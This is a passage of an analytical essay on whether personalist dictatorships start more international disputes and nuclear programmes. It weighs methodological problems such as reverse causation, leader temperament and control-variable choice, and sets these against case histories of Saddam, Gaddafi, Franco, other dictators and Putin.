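War gives a ruler grounds for arresting his rivals and makes his other colleagues less willing to remove him. When Kim Il Sung invaded South Korea in June 1950, he shared the leadership of the North with communists who had returned from China and the Soviet Union and with others who had worked underground in Korea. That winter he blamed Mu Chong, a general from the China group, for the loss of Pyongyang and dismissed him. In 1953 the police arrested Pak Hon-yong, the leader of the underground communists. Kim ended the war with far more power than he had at the start. Researchers who code his regime as personalist from the beginning would therefore attribute the war to dominance that he gained partly by fighting it.

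According to *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026), civil conflict similarly lets a dictator take power from his colleagues, because it is a temporary shock that changes what they want and what they are able to do. This is plausible because colleagues who would have replaced him in peacetime may fear that a split at the top would let the rebels win, and officers at the front can't easily plot in the capital.

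No comparable test seems to exist for wars between states, and the answer could be different there. A ruler who fears a foreign army needs capable generals, and Saddam gave some of his generals more freedom late in the war with Iran. Nam Kyu Kim found that territorial rivalries made juntas more likely, but not rule by bosses or strongmen. This also suggests that foreign threats don't usually produce personal rule. However, his categories don't identify leaders who gathered power inside a party regime, as Mao did.

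Foreign threats could either strengthen or weaken personal rule. Åsblad (2022), in *Danger all Along*, cites research showing that domestic opposition weakens when another state threatens the country, and that even mild threats increase support for the government. A ruler could use that support against his colleagues. But Åsblad also argues that elites resist strengthening the state when they have no share in running it, because the ruler might turn its new powers on them. In his data on autocracies from 1960 to 2009, those with power-sharing institutions responded to nearby military build-ups with more ambitious efforts to strengthen the state. He took the institutions as given, so his results don't show whether foreign threats weaken them.

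Civil war could create a false link between a ruler's power and his international disputes, even if wars between states never helped a ruler gain power. A civil war could increase the ruler's power, and it could also lead to international disputes when his army chases rebels into a neighbouring country or attacks a neighbour for arming them. Power and disputes would then rise together although neither caused the other.

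Researchers often use last year's personalism score to predict this year's disputes, so that the supposed cause comes first, but this doesn't establish causation because quarrels last for years. Suppose there are 1,000 constrained dictatorships, and 200 of them have a long-running quarrel with a neighbour. Those 200 have a 30 per cent chance of starting a dispute in any year, and the rest have a 5 per cent chance. Suppose also that personal rule has no effect on disputes, but half of the rulers who start one use it to push their colleagues aside. In the first year, 60 of the quarrelling countries and 40 of the others start disputes, so 50 regimes become personalist, 30 of them in countries with a quarrel. In the second year, 10 of these 50 start a dispute (20 per cent), compared with 90 of the other 950 (9.5 per cent). The regimes that were personalist the year before are about twice as likely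 to start a dispute, even though personal rule has no effect.

The direction of cause is also uncertain for nuclear programmes, since a large secret project gives a ruler a reason to expand his security services. Way and Weeks repeated their tests with a broader measure that also counts years in which a government only explored the nuclear option. This moves many starting dates back, sometimes to a time when the country had a different type of regime. On this measure, personalist regimes still had between 3.4 and 10 times the odds of other governments, depending on the control variables. That gives some reassurance that personal rule came before the nuclear programmes, but the long programmes in Libya and North Korea strongly influence these figures too.

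### The man and the institution

According to *Strongmen and Straw Men*, personalist regimes cause conflict partly because they select for leaders inclined to use force. Way and Weeks add that leaders with extreme, even tyrannical, personalities often create these regimes deliberately. If so, the leader's character may explain both the lack of constraints on him and the danger he poses.

Way and Weeks advise governments to discourage foreign leaders from amassing personal power, which is sound advice if a leader becomes more reckless once nobody can remove him. If his recklessness comes entirely from temperament, keeping a politburo around him would change little.

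Fixed effects control for a country's geography but not its ruler's temperament, because rulers change. Suppose a hawkish dictator who has purged his colleagues starts four disputes in ten years, and a cautious successor who shares power starts two in the next ten. Even if each would have done the same under any institutions, a fixed-effects model would attribute the whole difference to personal rule, because the ruler and the institutions changed at the same time. The Soviet Union went through such a double change in 1953. Weeks's fixed-effects estimates, odds ratios of about 1.3, may therefore still be too high.

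One remedy is to measure the leaders themselves. *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Horowitz, Stam and Cali Ellis, examines how leaders' backgrounds affect decisions to go to war. According to Daniel Serwer's review in War on the Rocks, *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, leaders were more likely to start wars if they had served in the military without seeing combat, had come to power in a coup or after fighting in a rebellion, or were older. Education, childhood poverty and birth order mattered less. Since many personalist rulers took power by force, some of their extra conflicts probably reflect the kind of men they were.

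According to the same book, these traits also often made more difference in autocracies than in democracies. That suggests that the effect of a leader's character depends partly on the institutions around him. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hawk starts four disputes a decade if nobody can restrain him and two if somebody can, and that a dove starts one in either case. If 80 per cent of personalist rulers are hawks, they average 3.4 disputes. If 40 per cent of constrained dictators are hawks, they average 1.4. Freeing the constrained dictators from their colleagues would raise their average only to 2.2. So of the gap of 2.0 disputes, 0.8 comes from the lack of constraints and 1.2 from the larger share of hawks. A study that didn't measure temperament would attribute the whole gap to the regime.

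Traits like these are crude guides to character. José Figueres led a successful rebellion in Costa Rica in 1948, which should mark him as a risk-taker, but he then abolished the army. The book's authors count that as a different kind of risk. Serwer also objected that their source on wars lists the Croatian president Franjo Tudjman as responsible for starting the Bosnian war and puts little blame on the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. A mistake like that matters more in a study of leaders than in a study of countries, because it attributes the war to the wrong leader.

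Beliefs could matter as well as temperament. Dan Reiter's introduction to Reiter and colleagues mentions Weisiger's suggestion that Communist ideology might explain some of Weeks's findings. Many of the regimes she classes as machines were Communist, so their restraint could come partly from party doctrine or Soviet control over allies. The change from Stalin to Khrushchev helps test this explanation, because the official ideology stayed much the same while the leader's colleagues gained power. But it can't separate the effect of the colleagues from the effect of replacing Stalin.

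### Rulers whom democracies attack

In *Why Democracies Fight Dictators*, the political scientist Madison Schramm finds that liberal democracies are more likely to attack authoritarian regimes that they see as personalist, although those regimes are not more likely to attack them (described in Macdonald 2025, *A new book asks*). Her explanation is that people blame a person more readily than a group and give more weight to information about a person than to abstract information. Since the Second World War, the word "dictator" has also reminded people of Hitler, so democratic leaders can see themselves as repeating a good war. Schramm argues that the result is anger more than fear, and that angry people accept more risk while frightened people avoid it.

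Her account is based on how foreigners see a regime, which can differ from who holds power in it. She became interested in the subject after seeing a New York billboard that showed Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president from 2005 to 2013, in front of a mushroom cloud. Ahmadinejad was never Iran's most powerful official, because he answered to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Schramm's two case studies are the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Gulf War of 1991. American and British leaders both fixated on Nasser's character in 1956, but only the British went to war, and the American government then pressed them to withdraw. So personal hostility alone doesn't produce an attack. In 1991 the coalition was responding to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, so it is hard to say how much Saddam's image contributed to the decision to fight.

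A dictator can be recorded as the aggressor even when a democracy was hostile first, because economic sanctions, support for exiles and covert plots usually don't count as initiating a dispute. Suppose there are 100 personalist rulers and 100 other dictators, all equally aggressive. Democracies put this kind of pressure on 40 of the personalist rulers and 20 of the others, and half of those under pressure respond by firing first. Five more in each group start disputes without provocation. The data would then show 25 initiations by personalist rulers and 15 by the others.

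Schramm's finding conflicts with Reiter and Stam's finding that dictatorships were more likely to be the challengers. Both could be right if they describe different stages of a conflict, since a dictator may make the first threat or seize the first ship and a democracy may then launch the attack. If they describe the same stage, one is wrong, and a researcher would have to go through the disputes one by one to find out which.

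Democracies' choice of targets can explain only part of the record. Saddam invaded Iran, Amin invaded Tanzania and Gaddafi sent his army into Chad, and none of those countries was a multiparty democracy at the time.

The threat of foreign intervention may help explain why personalist dictators seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks describe their regimes as tempting targets for intervention because they violate human rights, attack their neighbours and keep their people in poor living conditions. They warn that overthrowing rulers like Saddam and Gaddafi may make others more determined to get a bomb. If so, personal rule leads to nuclear programmes partly because of how other governments respond to it. A dictator who did not expect intervention would have less reason to start one.

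Goemans made a more general version of this point in his review of Weeks's book. Her theory explains conflict by regime type, which hardly changes from year to year, so it can't explain why a regime fought in 1938 and not in 1933. Something must have happened in between, such as an economic crisis or a rival's sudden weakness. He objected that one type of regime may experience more of these shocks than another. The personalist regimes in the data might then start more disputes even if every government would have responded to the same shocks in the same way.

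### Choosing control variables

Researchers usually allow for hostile neighbours and other differences by controlling for them, but controlling for the wrong thing can itself create bias. Way and Weeks take an example from labour economics. Education raises people's earnings partly by getting them into better-paid occupations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of people without degrees are managers, who earn 50, and the rest are clerks, who earn 20. Of those with degrees, 60 per cent are managers, who earn 52, and the rest are clerks, who earn 22. On average, people with degrees earn 40 and people without them earn 26, a difference of 14. Controlling for occupation shrinks the difference to 2, because it leaves out most of the effect of education, which comes from helping people become managers.

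Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, because occupation comes after the "treatment" of education and partly results from it. Way and Weeks argue that past disputes and rivalries can likewise result from personal rule, since a ruler can make enemies and then want a bomb to deter them. They therefore preferred to control for the number of neighbouring states, which strongly predicts conflict but is not caused by the ruler.

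Post-treatment bias can also make an effect look larger. Way and Weeks point out that personal rule might hold back a country's economy and so make it less able to build weapons. Controlling for military and industrial capacity would then remove one way personal rule discourages nuclear programmes and leave only the ways it encourages them. They still included capacity in some models, because it might also be a cause of both personal rule and nuclear programmes.

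Their choice is weak because the number of neighbours is a poor measure of the danger they pose. South Korea has one land border and Austria has eight, but Austria is not in more danger. Many rivalries also began before the ruler came to power, as Iran and Iraq's dispute over the Shatt al-Arab waterway did long before Saddam. Rivalry can be a cause of conflict that a study should control for, but it can also be a result of earlier personal rule. A study that leaves rivalry out may therefore overstate the effect of personal rule, while one that controls for it may miss the effect of enemies the ruler made.

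Way and Weeks tried both. Using Singh and Way's dates and controlling for capacity and the number of neighbours, they estimated a coefficient of 2.37 on personalist rule. It rose to between 2.55 and 2.87 when they replaced the number of neighbours with one of three measures of rivalry, or with involvement in disputes. With Jo and Gartzke's dates, it rose from 3.26 to between 3.47 and 3.81. If hostile surroundings explained why personalist regimes seek nuclear weapons, we would expect these better measures of hostility to lower the estimate. The increases are smaller than the margin of error, so they don't show that the true effect is larger. In the research on disputes, however, the choice of measure matters a great deal, as Kim's results for strongmen showed.

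Researchers could avoid much of the dilemma by measuring a country's disputes in, say, the ten years before the ruler took office. Those disputes would show whether he inherited a dangerous neighbourhood, since he can't have caused them. The method works less well when he succeeded another personalist ruler or was already powerful before taking office, as Saddam was before 1979.

### Deaths in office and changes within a reign

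A better test would use changes in personal rule that are unrelated to an approaching conflict. A ruler's natural death comes close, since a stroke or heart attack doesn't usually depend on relations with the neighbours. In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used leaders' deaths in office to study economic growth, and found that a change of leader affected growth, particularly in autocracies with few constraints on the ruler.

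The equivalent study of conflict would compare two kinds of succession. When Kim Il Sung died in 1994 and Hafez al-Assad in 2000, their sons inherited largely the same systems, so the leader changed more than the institutions did. After Stalin and Mao died, both changed. If disputes fall only when colleagues regain power, the institutions probably matter, but if they fall just as much when a son takes over, the founder's character probably explains more. The date of death may be a matter of chance, but who takes over isn't, because a father who leaves power to his son has usually spent years removing anyone who could object.

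There may also be too few deaths to detect a modest effect. Suppose that 30 personalist rulers die in office, constrained leaders succeed them, and a researcher counts disputes for ten years before and after each death. If each ruler started one dispute every four years, there would be 75 before the deaths. If personalist rulers start 1.3 times as many disputes as constrained leaders, there would be about 58 afterwards, and a standard test would detect the difference only about one time in three. If they start 2.9 times as many, there would be about 26 afterwards, and the test would almost certainly detect the difference.

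The other approach follows a single ruler as he gains power. Comparing Mao in 1950 with Mao in 1970 rules out differences between one man and another, and yearly scores such as Wright's make this possible for many dictators. But a ruler also gets older and more secure over the same years. *Why Leaders Fight* found that older leaders take greater risks, especially in democracies, and Valenzuela Correa and Smith found that autocrats enter more disputes the longer they rule. Researchers would therefore need a second group of dictators who aged in office without gaining power over their colleagues. If disputes rose from one to three a decade among rulers who gained power and from one to two among those who didn't, the concentration of power would account for one extra dispute a decade. Conflict could still have let the first group gain power, so researchers would also have to check whether their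 disputes had begun to rise beforehand.

No study of international conflict seems to have used either design in full. Valenzuela Correa and Smith came closest to the second, but they measured time in office, not personal power. The designs are difficult to use partly because the yearly scores are noisy and affected by hindsight.

Researchers could also start from the shocks that Goemans described. After the 1979 revolution, all of Iran's neighbours could see that its army was in disarray, but only Iraq invaded. One case proves little, but a study could list similar opportunities and compare how different types of government responded to each. That would come closer to showing whether another regime in Iraq's position would have attacked.

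### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Even without a better test, we can calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to produce the existing results by itself. Weeks's odds ratios range from about 1.3, for personalist rulers when she compared countries with themselves, to 2.9, for strongmen compared with democracies in her main analysis. Disputes are rare, so these are close to the ratios of the rates at which disputes begin.

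Personalist regimes could start more disputes because more of them have hostile neighbours, even if personal rule has no effect. Suppose a hostile neighbour raises the number of disputes a country starts from one a decade to three. If 20 of every 100 other regimes have such a neighbour, those 100 regimes start 20 × 3 + 80 = 140 disputes in a decade. If 41 of every 100 personalist regimes have one, those 100 start 41 × 3 + 59 = 182, or 1.3 times as many.

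In general, if the hidden cause multiplies disputes by k and is present in a share p₁ of personalist regimes and p₀ of others, the false ratio is

(1 + p₁(k − 1)) / (1 + p₀(k − 1))

The table keeps p₀ at 20 per cent and shows how common the hidden cause would have to be among personalist regimes.

| Effect of the hidden cause on disputes | Share of personalist regimes needed for a ratio of 1.3 | Share needed for a ratio of 2.9 |
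| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles them | 56% | Impossible |
| Triples them | 41% | Impossible |
| Multiplies them by six | 32% | 96% |
| Multiplies them by ten | 29% | 79% |

Epidemiologists summarise this kind of calculation with the E-value, which is R + √(R(R − 1)) for a ratio R. It is about 1.9 for a ratio of 1.3 and about 5.2 for a ratio of 2.9. A hidden cause could explain the whole ratio of 1.3 if it nearly doubled the rate of disputes and was nearly twice as common among personalist regimes.

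An aggressive temperament could account for all of the smaller ratio if it doubled the number of disputes and were present in 56 per cent of personalist rulers and 20 per cent of other leaders. That is quite believable, given how personalist rulers come to power. Fixed effects wouldn't remove this bias, because temperament changes whenever the ruler does.

Most of the larger ratio disappeared in Weeks's fixed-effects comparison, although it looks much less likely to be due to other causes. Few single causes could remove so much of it, but several together could. For example, a country with a contested border may also have a large army and a history of coups.

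The same arithmetic can be applied to nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks's basic hazard ratio for starting a programme was 2.49, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz estimated that former rebels were about 6.4 times as likely as other leaders to pursue the bomb. If former rebels led 20 per cent of the other regimes, they would have to lead about 77 per cent of the personalist ones to explain the whole 2.49. That share is high but not absurd, since Fuhrmann and Horowitz count officers who staged coups as rebels. But personal rule may account for some of the 6.4, because rebels who win often end up with nobody able to restrain them.

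## Case histories of reckless and cautious dictators

Case histories can show how a regime decided to start a war, including who was in the room, what the ruler knew and whether anyone objected, which data sets on war leave out. Dictators rarely open the records of such decisions, and historians may wait decades to learn how Vladimir Putin decided to invade Ukraine. Iraq is an exception, because American forces captured millions of state records there during and after the 2003 invasion, including recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers. Until then, scholars relied heavily on published sources and the occasional memoir or defector, according to *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb* (2011), an article from the American think tank FPRI. The recordings are also biased, because everyone who spoke knew that Saddam was listening.

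### Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980

On 16 September 1980, six days before Iraq invaded Iran, Saddam met leaders of the Ba'ath Party and the Revolutionary Command Council, Iraq's highest governing body. *Saddam Hussein and His Advisers Discussing Iraq's Decision to Go to War* (1980), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, is a translated transcript of the meeting. Saddam wanted to cancel the 1975 agreement in which Iraq had accepted a border down the middle of the Shatt al-Arab waterway and Iran had agreed to stop supporting Kurdish rebels. The party's National Command had approved the cancellation a few days earlier, and he planned to announce it the day after the meeting, so the meeting came too late to change much.

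Even so, two of those present raised much of what later went wrong in the war, which lasted almost eight years. Shibli al-Aisamy, a senior party figure, asked how Iraq would avoid a long war that drained its resources. Ali Abu Hassan warned that taking the waterway could lead to full-scale war and draw in the oil installations. He added that the Soviet Union wouldn't supply ammunition for long, and that Khomeini would die before he compromised. Saddam agreed with several of these points. He admitted that nobody could guarantee Soviet supplies, and said oil facilities might burn on both sides because "this is war".

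These warnings are evidence against the simplest version of the argument that advisers withhold bad news. But both men also praised the decision, and Abu Hassan added that he might be wrong. Neither asked for a delay. In July 1979, days after becoming president, Saddam had denounced dozens of party officials at a filmed meeting and had about twenty of them shot, so his colleagues knew that opposing him could get them killed. The meeting where the two men warned him fits the argument about vetoes better, because Saddam heard about the risks from people who couldn't stop him.

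Saddam's advisers were much less candid about the land war. Izzat al-Duri, one of his closest deputies, expected a large Iranian response but thought Iran would be out of its mind to attempt one, because it would lose. Saddam asked the defence minister, Adnan Khairallah, what was stopping Iraq from taking the Iranian town of Qasr-e Shirin. Khairallah, his cousin and brother-in-law, answered, "Nothing." According to Iran Times, a later history based on captured records describes a bizarre lack of planning for the invasion and an officer corps that Saddam had purged to keep it loyal.

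Saddam was also plainly ambitious. He told the meeting that one choice among hundreds could define an era, and al-Duri called the moment a historic chance to raise Iraq's standing among the Arabs. But Saddam had backed down in 1975, when he expected to lose. He explained that he had signed that year's agreement, which pained him, because Iraq had nearly run out of artillery shells and had only three heavy bombs left for its air force. Temperament alone therefore doesn't explain why he went to war in 1980, when he thought Iran's army was in a miserable state.

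### Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990

The usual explanation for the invasion of Kuwait is money. Iraq owed an estimated $80 billion after the war with Iran, and its oil revenue in 1989 was about half the prewar level. Kuwait had refused to cancel Iraq's debts and was pumping about 2 million barrels of oil a day against a quota of 1.5 million, which helped keep prices low. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell 2023) argues from captured records and memoirs that Saddam acted mainly out of fear. As Soviet power declined, he expected about five years of American dominance, and he believed that the United States and Israel would use that time to destroy his regime. He came to see Kuwait's overproduction as part of the plot.

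In Chardell's account, very few people took part in the decision to invade Kuwait. Saddam discussed using force with his closest advisers on 27 June 1990, and the government drew up two plans, one to seize two islands and a border strip no more than 50 kilometres deep, and the other to take the whole country. The smaller plan was more likely until late July, when Saddam concluded that holding all of Kuwait would give him more leverage over the United States and Israel. Shortly before midnight on 1 August, he and a handful of officials decided to go ahead, and Iraqi troops crossed the border within hours.

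The information that reached Saddam tended to confirm what he already believed. In May, Iraqi military intelligence warned of an imminent Israeli strike and linked it to the shrinking Soviet role in the region, as Saddam had in a February speech. Chardell treats the report as evidence that the fear was sincere, but officials who knew Saddam's opinion would probably have written something similar anyway. In July, Iraqi agents listened in as Kuwait's ambassador told the American ambassador that Iraqi threats worried him. Saddam took the conversation as proof that the two governments were working together. His fears had some basis. American officials did warn Israel that spring not to attack Iraq, though it is still unclear whether Israel was planning to.

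Chardell rejects the common view that Saddam expected the United States to tolerate the invasion or Moscow to rescue him. On this account, Saddam's main mistake was about what would happen if he kept the peace. The threshold formula, in which a leader attacks if his chance of winning is high enough, set the value of peace at zero. If the accountable leader in that example believed he would lose 6 units by keeping the peace, his threshold would fall from 0.64 to (2 + 12 − 6)/22, or 0.36, the unaccountable ruler's original threshold. The unaccountable ruler, with the same belief, would attack however low his chance of winning.

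Weeks sees the same invasion as a gamble that a leader who was less megalomaniacal and more afraid of punishment would have avoided, according to a review of her book in Reiter and colleagues. Chardell thinks writers too often explain it by Saddam's supposed megalomania and greed. Saddam's later claims that he had no choice were self-serving, but Chardell shows that they match what he and his officials said, in public and private, in the months before the invasion. If Chardell is right, personal rule contributed to the invasion mainly by leaving nobody with both the standing and the incentive to tell Saddam he might be wrong about the plot. A government with several independent centres of power could have made the same mistake, but someone in it would have had more reason to question the evidence.

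### The Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconstructed both nuclear programmes from documents and interviews with scientists and former officials. In *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016), she explains that a personalist ruler can easily launch a programme because few people can block it, but struggles to run one because he has weakened the institutions that would manage and check it. This fits the statistical pattern that personalist rulers start more programmes and finish fewer.

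On The Page 99 Test (2016), a blog where authors discuss page 99 of their books, she describes a meeting of Iraq's atomic energy commission in April 1987. Two years earlier the scientists had promised Saddam a breakthrough. The head of the programme, Jafar, now reported that they would miss the deadline. They had put most of their resources into enriching uranium by separating its isotopes with magnets, and pilot trials of this method still didn't give reliable results. His colleagues first asked whether Saddam would hear about this. After hours of discussion, they made sure that he did not.

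The party leaders in 1980 had been fairly open, but these men hid the truth. One likely reason is that the scientists would have been blamed for missing the deadline, whereas Aisamy and Abu Hassan were discussing the risks of someone else's plan. Saddam suspected that his scientists weren't telling him everything, but he had no reliable officials who could check.

In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) judges that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. A ruler who saw the bomb as his main protection should have waited to invade. She finds that neither Saddam nor Gaddafi made the bomb his first priority, which weakens the argument that personalist rulers seek nuclear weapons above all to stay in power. Another possible explanation, based on Chardell's account, is that Saddam did not wait because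 he thought he would be overthrown or attacked before the bomb was ready.

Libya's nuclear programme was far worse than Iraq's. Saddam had split Iraq's state into competing parts, but Gaddafi dismantled Libya's in pursuit of what he called a stateless society. Some staff didn't come to work because of the commute, and others took second jobs because their pay was low, so laboratories stood empty when the programme was supposed to be growing. During Libya's conflict with Egypt in 1977, the programme's Egyptian staff effectively went on strike for better conditions.

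On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. Cirincione and Prasad (2004), in *One Year Later in Libya*, report that it then let international officials inspect ten undisclosed sites and remove the key components. American officials credited the invasion of Iraq, and secret talks had begun in March 2003, the month of the invasion. But an explanation published by Good Authority traces the decision to the 1990s, when Gaddafi was worried about opposition at home and wanted to rejoin the world economy. He pursued both economic reintegration and the bomb for years, then traded a failing programme for better relations with the United States and Britain.

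Two other accounts support this longer history. In an essay that draws on Braut-Hegghammer's book, Peck describes Libyan studies of the costs and benefits of nuclear weapons, in which officials concluded that the weapons were a passive deterrent with no positive results. A ruler gains nothing by disarming if foreign governments intend to remove him anyway, and *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of American and British pressure on Libya, argues that no deal was possible until Washington gave up its aim of overthrowing Gaddafi.

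Gaddafi's decision fits the idea that personalist rulers judge nuclear weapons by whether they help them survive. Survival may have been a reason for him to seek a bomb in 1970, and it was a reason to stop by 2003. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011, which has given other rulers a reason to continue their own programmes. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* points out that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes then lost their regimes and their lives. According to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*, North Korea's state news agency cited both men in 2016 as a warning against giving up nuclear weapons.

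### Four dictators who mostly avoided war

Francisco Franco, António Salazar, Alfredo Stroessner and Hosni Mubarak ruled for a combined total of about 136 years, and none started a war with another state after consolidating power. Researchers often treat all four as personalist rulers, though Geddes classifies Stroessner's Paraguay and Mubarak's Egypt as mixed regimes with party and military features.

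Franco, who ruled Spain from 1939 to 1975, was cautious partly because Hitler refused his terms for entering the Second World War. In October 1940 Franco asked for French territory in North Africa and large deliveries of food, fuel and arms, which Hitler would not promise. Spain was hungry after its civil war, and the British navy could cut off its imports. Britain also secretly paid several Spanish generals to argue for neutrality, so it evidently thought that people around Franco could influence him. Franco did send a division of volunteers to fight the Soviet Union. When Moroccan irregulars attacked the Spanish enclave of Ifni in 1957, Spain fought back with French help, but then gave Morocco a strip of territory nearby.

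Salazar, an economics professor who governed Portugal from 1932 to 1968, kept the country out of the Second World War but was not cautious about its empire. In April 1961 his defence minister tried to force a change of policy in Africa, and Salazar dismissed him and took over the ministry himself. When India seized Goa that December, Salazar ordered the outnumbered garrison to fight to the death. Its commander surrendered within two days, and Salazar stayed in office. He went on to fight independence movements in Angola, Guinea and Mozambique. Most studies of international conflict leave these wars out because they were not between states. The wars continued after he left office, and in 1974 middle-ranking officers who were tired of them overthrew his successor, much as Sudduth's work on civil wars would predict.

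Stroessner seized power in Paraguay in 1954 and held it until 1989. He sent a small contingent to join the American-led occupation of the Dominican Republic in 1965, but never fought a neighbour. His country lies between Brazil and Argentina, which had devastated it in a war in the 1860s.

Mubarak ruled Egypt from 1981 to 2011 and kept the peace treaty with Israel that his predecessor had signed. In July 1990 he arranged the last talks between Iraq and Kuwait, and after Iraq invaded he sent troops to the coalition against Saddam. In 1995 gunmen tried to kill him in Addis Ababa, and Egypt blamed Sudan. Egyptian forces clashed with Sudanese police in a disputed border area, but Mubarak did not invade. He had a far stronger army than Sudan, a territorial claim and a personal grievance, so his restraint is better evidence of caution than the years without a crisis.

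There are four common explanations for this restraint, and each runs into at least one awkward case.

| Explanation | Where it fits | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ruler fears a successful general | Mubarak dismissed a popular defence minister in 1989 | Saddam feared his officers and still attacked two neighbours |
| The state is too weak | Spain in 1940, Paraguay | Idi Amin's Uganda was weak and invaded Tanzania |
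| A foreign protector would object | Egypt, which received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid | Argentina's junta counted on American goodwill and invaded the Falklands |
| The ruler's aims are mainly domestic | Stroessner | Franco wanted French Morocco |

Weakness best explains the caution of Franco in 1940 and of Stroessner, while American support best explains Mubarak's. A protector can make a ruler feel safe without a war, and can threaten to withdraw its support if he starts one. Saddam had no such protector in 1990, and believed that the United States was trying to destroy him.

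The four men's routes to power only partly support Weeks's argument that violent careers select violent rulers. Military rulers brought Salazar into government to manage the finances, and Mubarak was vice-president when gunmen killed Anwar Sadat. Neither took power by force or started a war between states. But Franco won a civil war and Stroessner led a coup, and they were no more warlike than the other two. None of the four set out to remake the politics of other countries, which is consistent with the finding that personalist regimes born in revolutions are especially dangerous.

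### Argentina in 1982 and Japan in 1941

In Argentina and Japan, the people who could remove the leader wanted war. Admiral Jorge Anaya, the commander of the Argentine navy, had backed Galtieri's bid for the presidency on condition that he act on the Falklands, according to histories Goemans cites in Reiter and colleagues. On 6 January 1982 the junta decided to invade, almost three months before the mass protests that preceded the landing. This timing weakens the view that Galtieri invaded simply to distract the public. The case also shows that an audience can punish a leader for keeping the peace.

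Weisiger argues that the plan was risky but not foolish. In earlier secret talks, Britain had been willing to hand over the islands if the inhabitants agreed. Retaking them would mean landing troops thousands of miles from home with no base nearby, and the junta could reasonably hope that Britain would accept a bloodless occupation. Weeks accepts that the decision can be rationalised, but thinks civilians would have tried the United Nations first and paid more attention to British domestic politics.

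Weisiger also asks why the same regime accepted a diplomatic process with Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel, even though the process went against it. The junta came close to attacking Chile in December 1978, then agreed to mediation by the pope. One likely reason is that Chile had an army next door, while a few dozen British marines were guarding the Falklands. Regime type can't explain the different outcomes, because it was the same in both cases.

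Japan had no single dominant ruler when it attacked the United States in December 1941. Its 1889 constitution let the army or navy bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister or refusing to name one. Downes notes that they used this power more than once, including in 1940. In October 1941 the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, resigned after his army minister, General Hideki Tojo, refused to consider withdrawing troops from China, and Tojo replaced him. By then the United States had cut off Japan's oil, and the navy argued that its reserves would last about two years.

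The Japanese leaders consulted one another a great deal. At a long conference on 1 November, the foreign and finance ministers questioned whether Japan should fight at all, but they gave way the next day. Several admirals doubted that Japan could win a long war, but the navy wouldn't formally say so after spending years demanding money and steel to fight the Americans. The navy had no dictator to fear, but it withheld bad news because admitting weakness would have helped the army compete with it for resources. This is close to what Brooks's theory predicts when rival leaders share power.

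Neither case contradicts the claim that constrained regimes start fewer wars on average, especially as Weeks expects juntas to be more belligerent than machines.

### Why the average leaves so many exceptions

| | Reckless | Cautious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalist | Saddam in 1980 and 1990, Amin in 1978 | Stroessner, Mubarak, Franco after 1945, Salazar outside the empire |
| Not personalist | Argentina in 1982, Japan in 1941 | Mexico under its long-ruling party, Malaysia under Mahathir Mohamad |

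Every box has examples, so the table can't show which kind of regime is more dangerous. That depends on how many regimes belong in each box, and famous cases are a poor guide because historians write far more about invasions than about peaceful years. The Mexican and Malaysian cases deserve more attention because Weisiger found, in a preliminary check described in Reiter and colleagues, that non-communist party regimes like these were the main source of Weeks's result that machines are peaceful.

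War is also rare even among the more dangerous regimes. Saddam started wars in only two of his 24 years as president. Weisiger's figures for the data in Weeks's book, which cover 1945 to 2000, add up to 1,132 country-years of personalist rule. Mukhametov's list, which uses different categories and runs to 2007, includes seven wars started by personalist regimes. That suggests a rate of very roughly half a per cent a year. If other dictators started wars half as often, about 95 out of 100 of them would have started none after twenty years in power, compared with about 90 out of 100 personalist rulers. The personalist rulers would be twice as dangerous, but most of them would still look peaceful.

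At that rate, four personalist rulers chosen at random would have about a 50 per cent chance of ruling for a combined 136 years without starting a war. At the lower rate for other dictators, the chance would be about 71 per cent. The record of these four would therefore be weak evidence against the theory even if they had been chosen at random, and they are famous examples precisely because they were peaceful.

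The average can also hide large differences between rulers. A rate of half a per cent a year could mean that every personalist ruler has the same small risk of starting a war, or that 90 out of 100 have almost none and the other ten have a 5 per cent risk. The cases fit the second possibility better. Saddam had territorial claims, neighbours who looked weak and no protector to lose. Stroessner had no such claims or neighbours, and he did have a protector to lose.

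## Personal rule in Russia and China and forecasts of their conduct

Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping both claim land that a weaker neighbour governs, and neither has a foreign protector whose help he would lose by attacking. In those respects they resemble Saddam more than Stroessner. Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and much of the recent writing on personal rule is about whether Xi will attack Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims.

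### How Putin gathered power

Putin won the presidency in 2000 in a reasonably fair election, according to a scholar whom the University of Pennsylvania interviewed after the invasion. New leaders often face retired predecessors and an old guard who can restrain them, but Boris Yeltsin had lost the public's respect, and few people around him could restrain Putin. Putin gave important people control over parts of the state or its wealth, and they gave him more power in return. In this account, he was clearly a personalist leader by the end of his second term in 2008.

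Putin removed rival centres of power in the same years. In October 2003 police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, Russia's richest man, who had been financing opposition parties, and the state later took over most of his oil company. In 2004 Putin ended direct elections for regional governors and began choosing them himself. He had run the FSB, the main successor to the KGB, before he became prime minister, and many of his appointees came from the security services. In 2016 he created a National Guard and put his former chief bodyguard in command.

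In July 2020 Russians voted for constitutional amendments that let Putin run for two more terms and rule until 2036. Bederke wrote in *The Rise of Personalism in Russia* (2020) that they would in effect make him president for life. But the vote mostly extended how long he could hold the power he already had. Wright's yearly index of personalism is a better measure of the earlier changes, but it ends in 2010, so it covers only Putin's first decade and none of Xi's rule.

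### Whether China is still a machine

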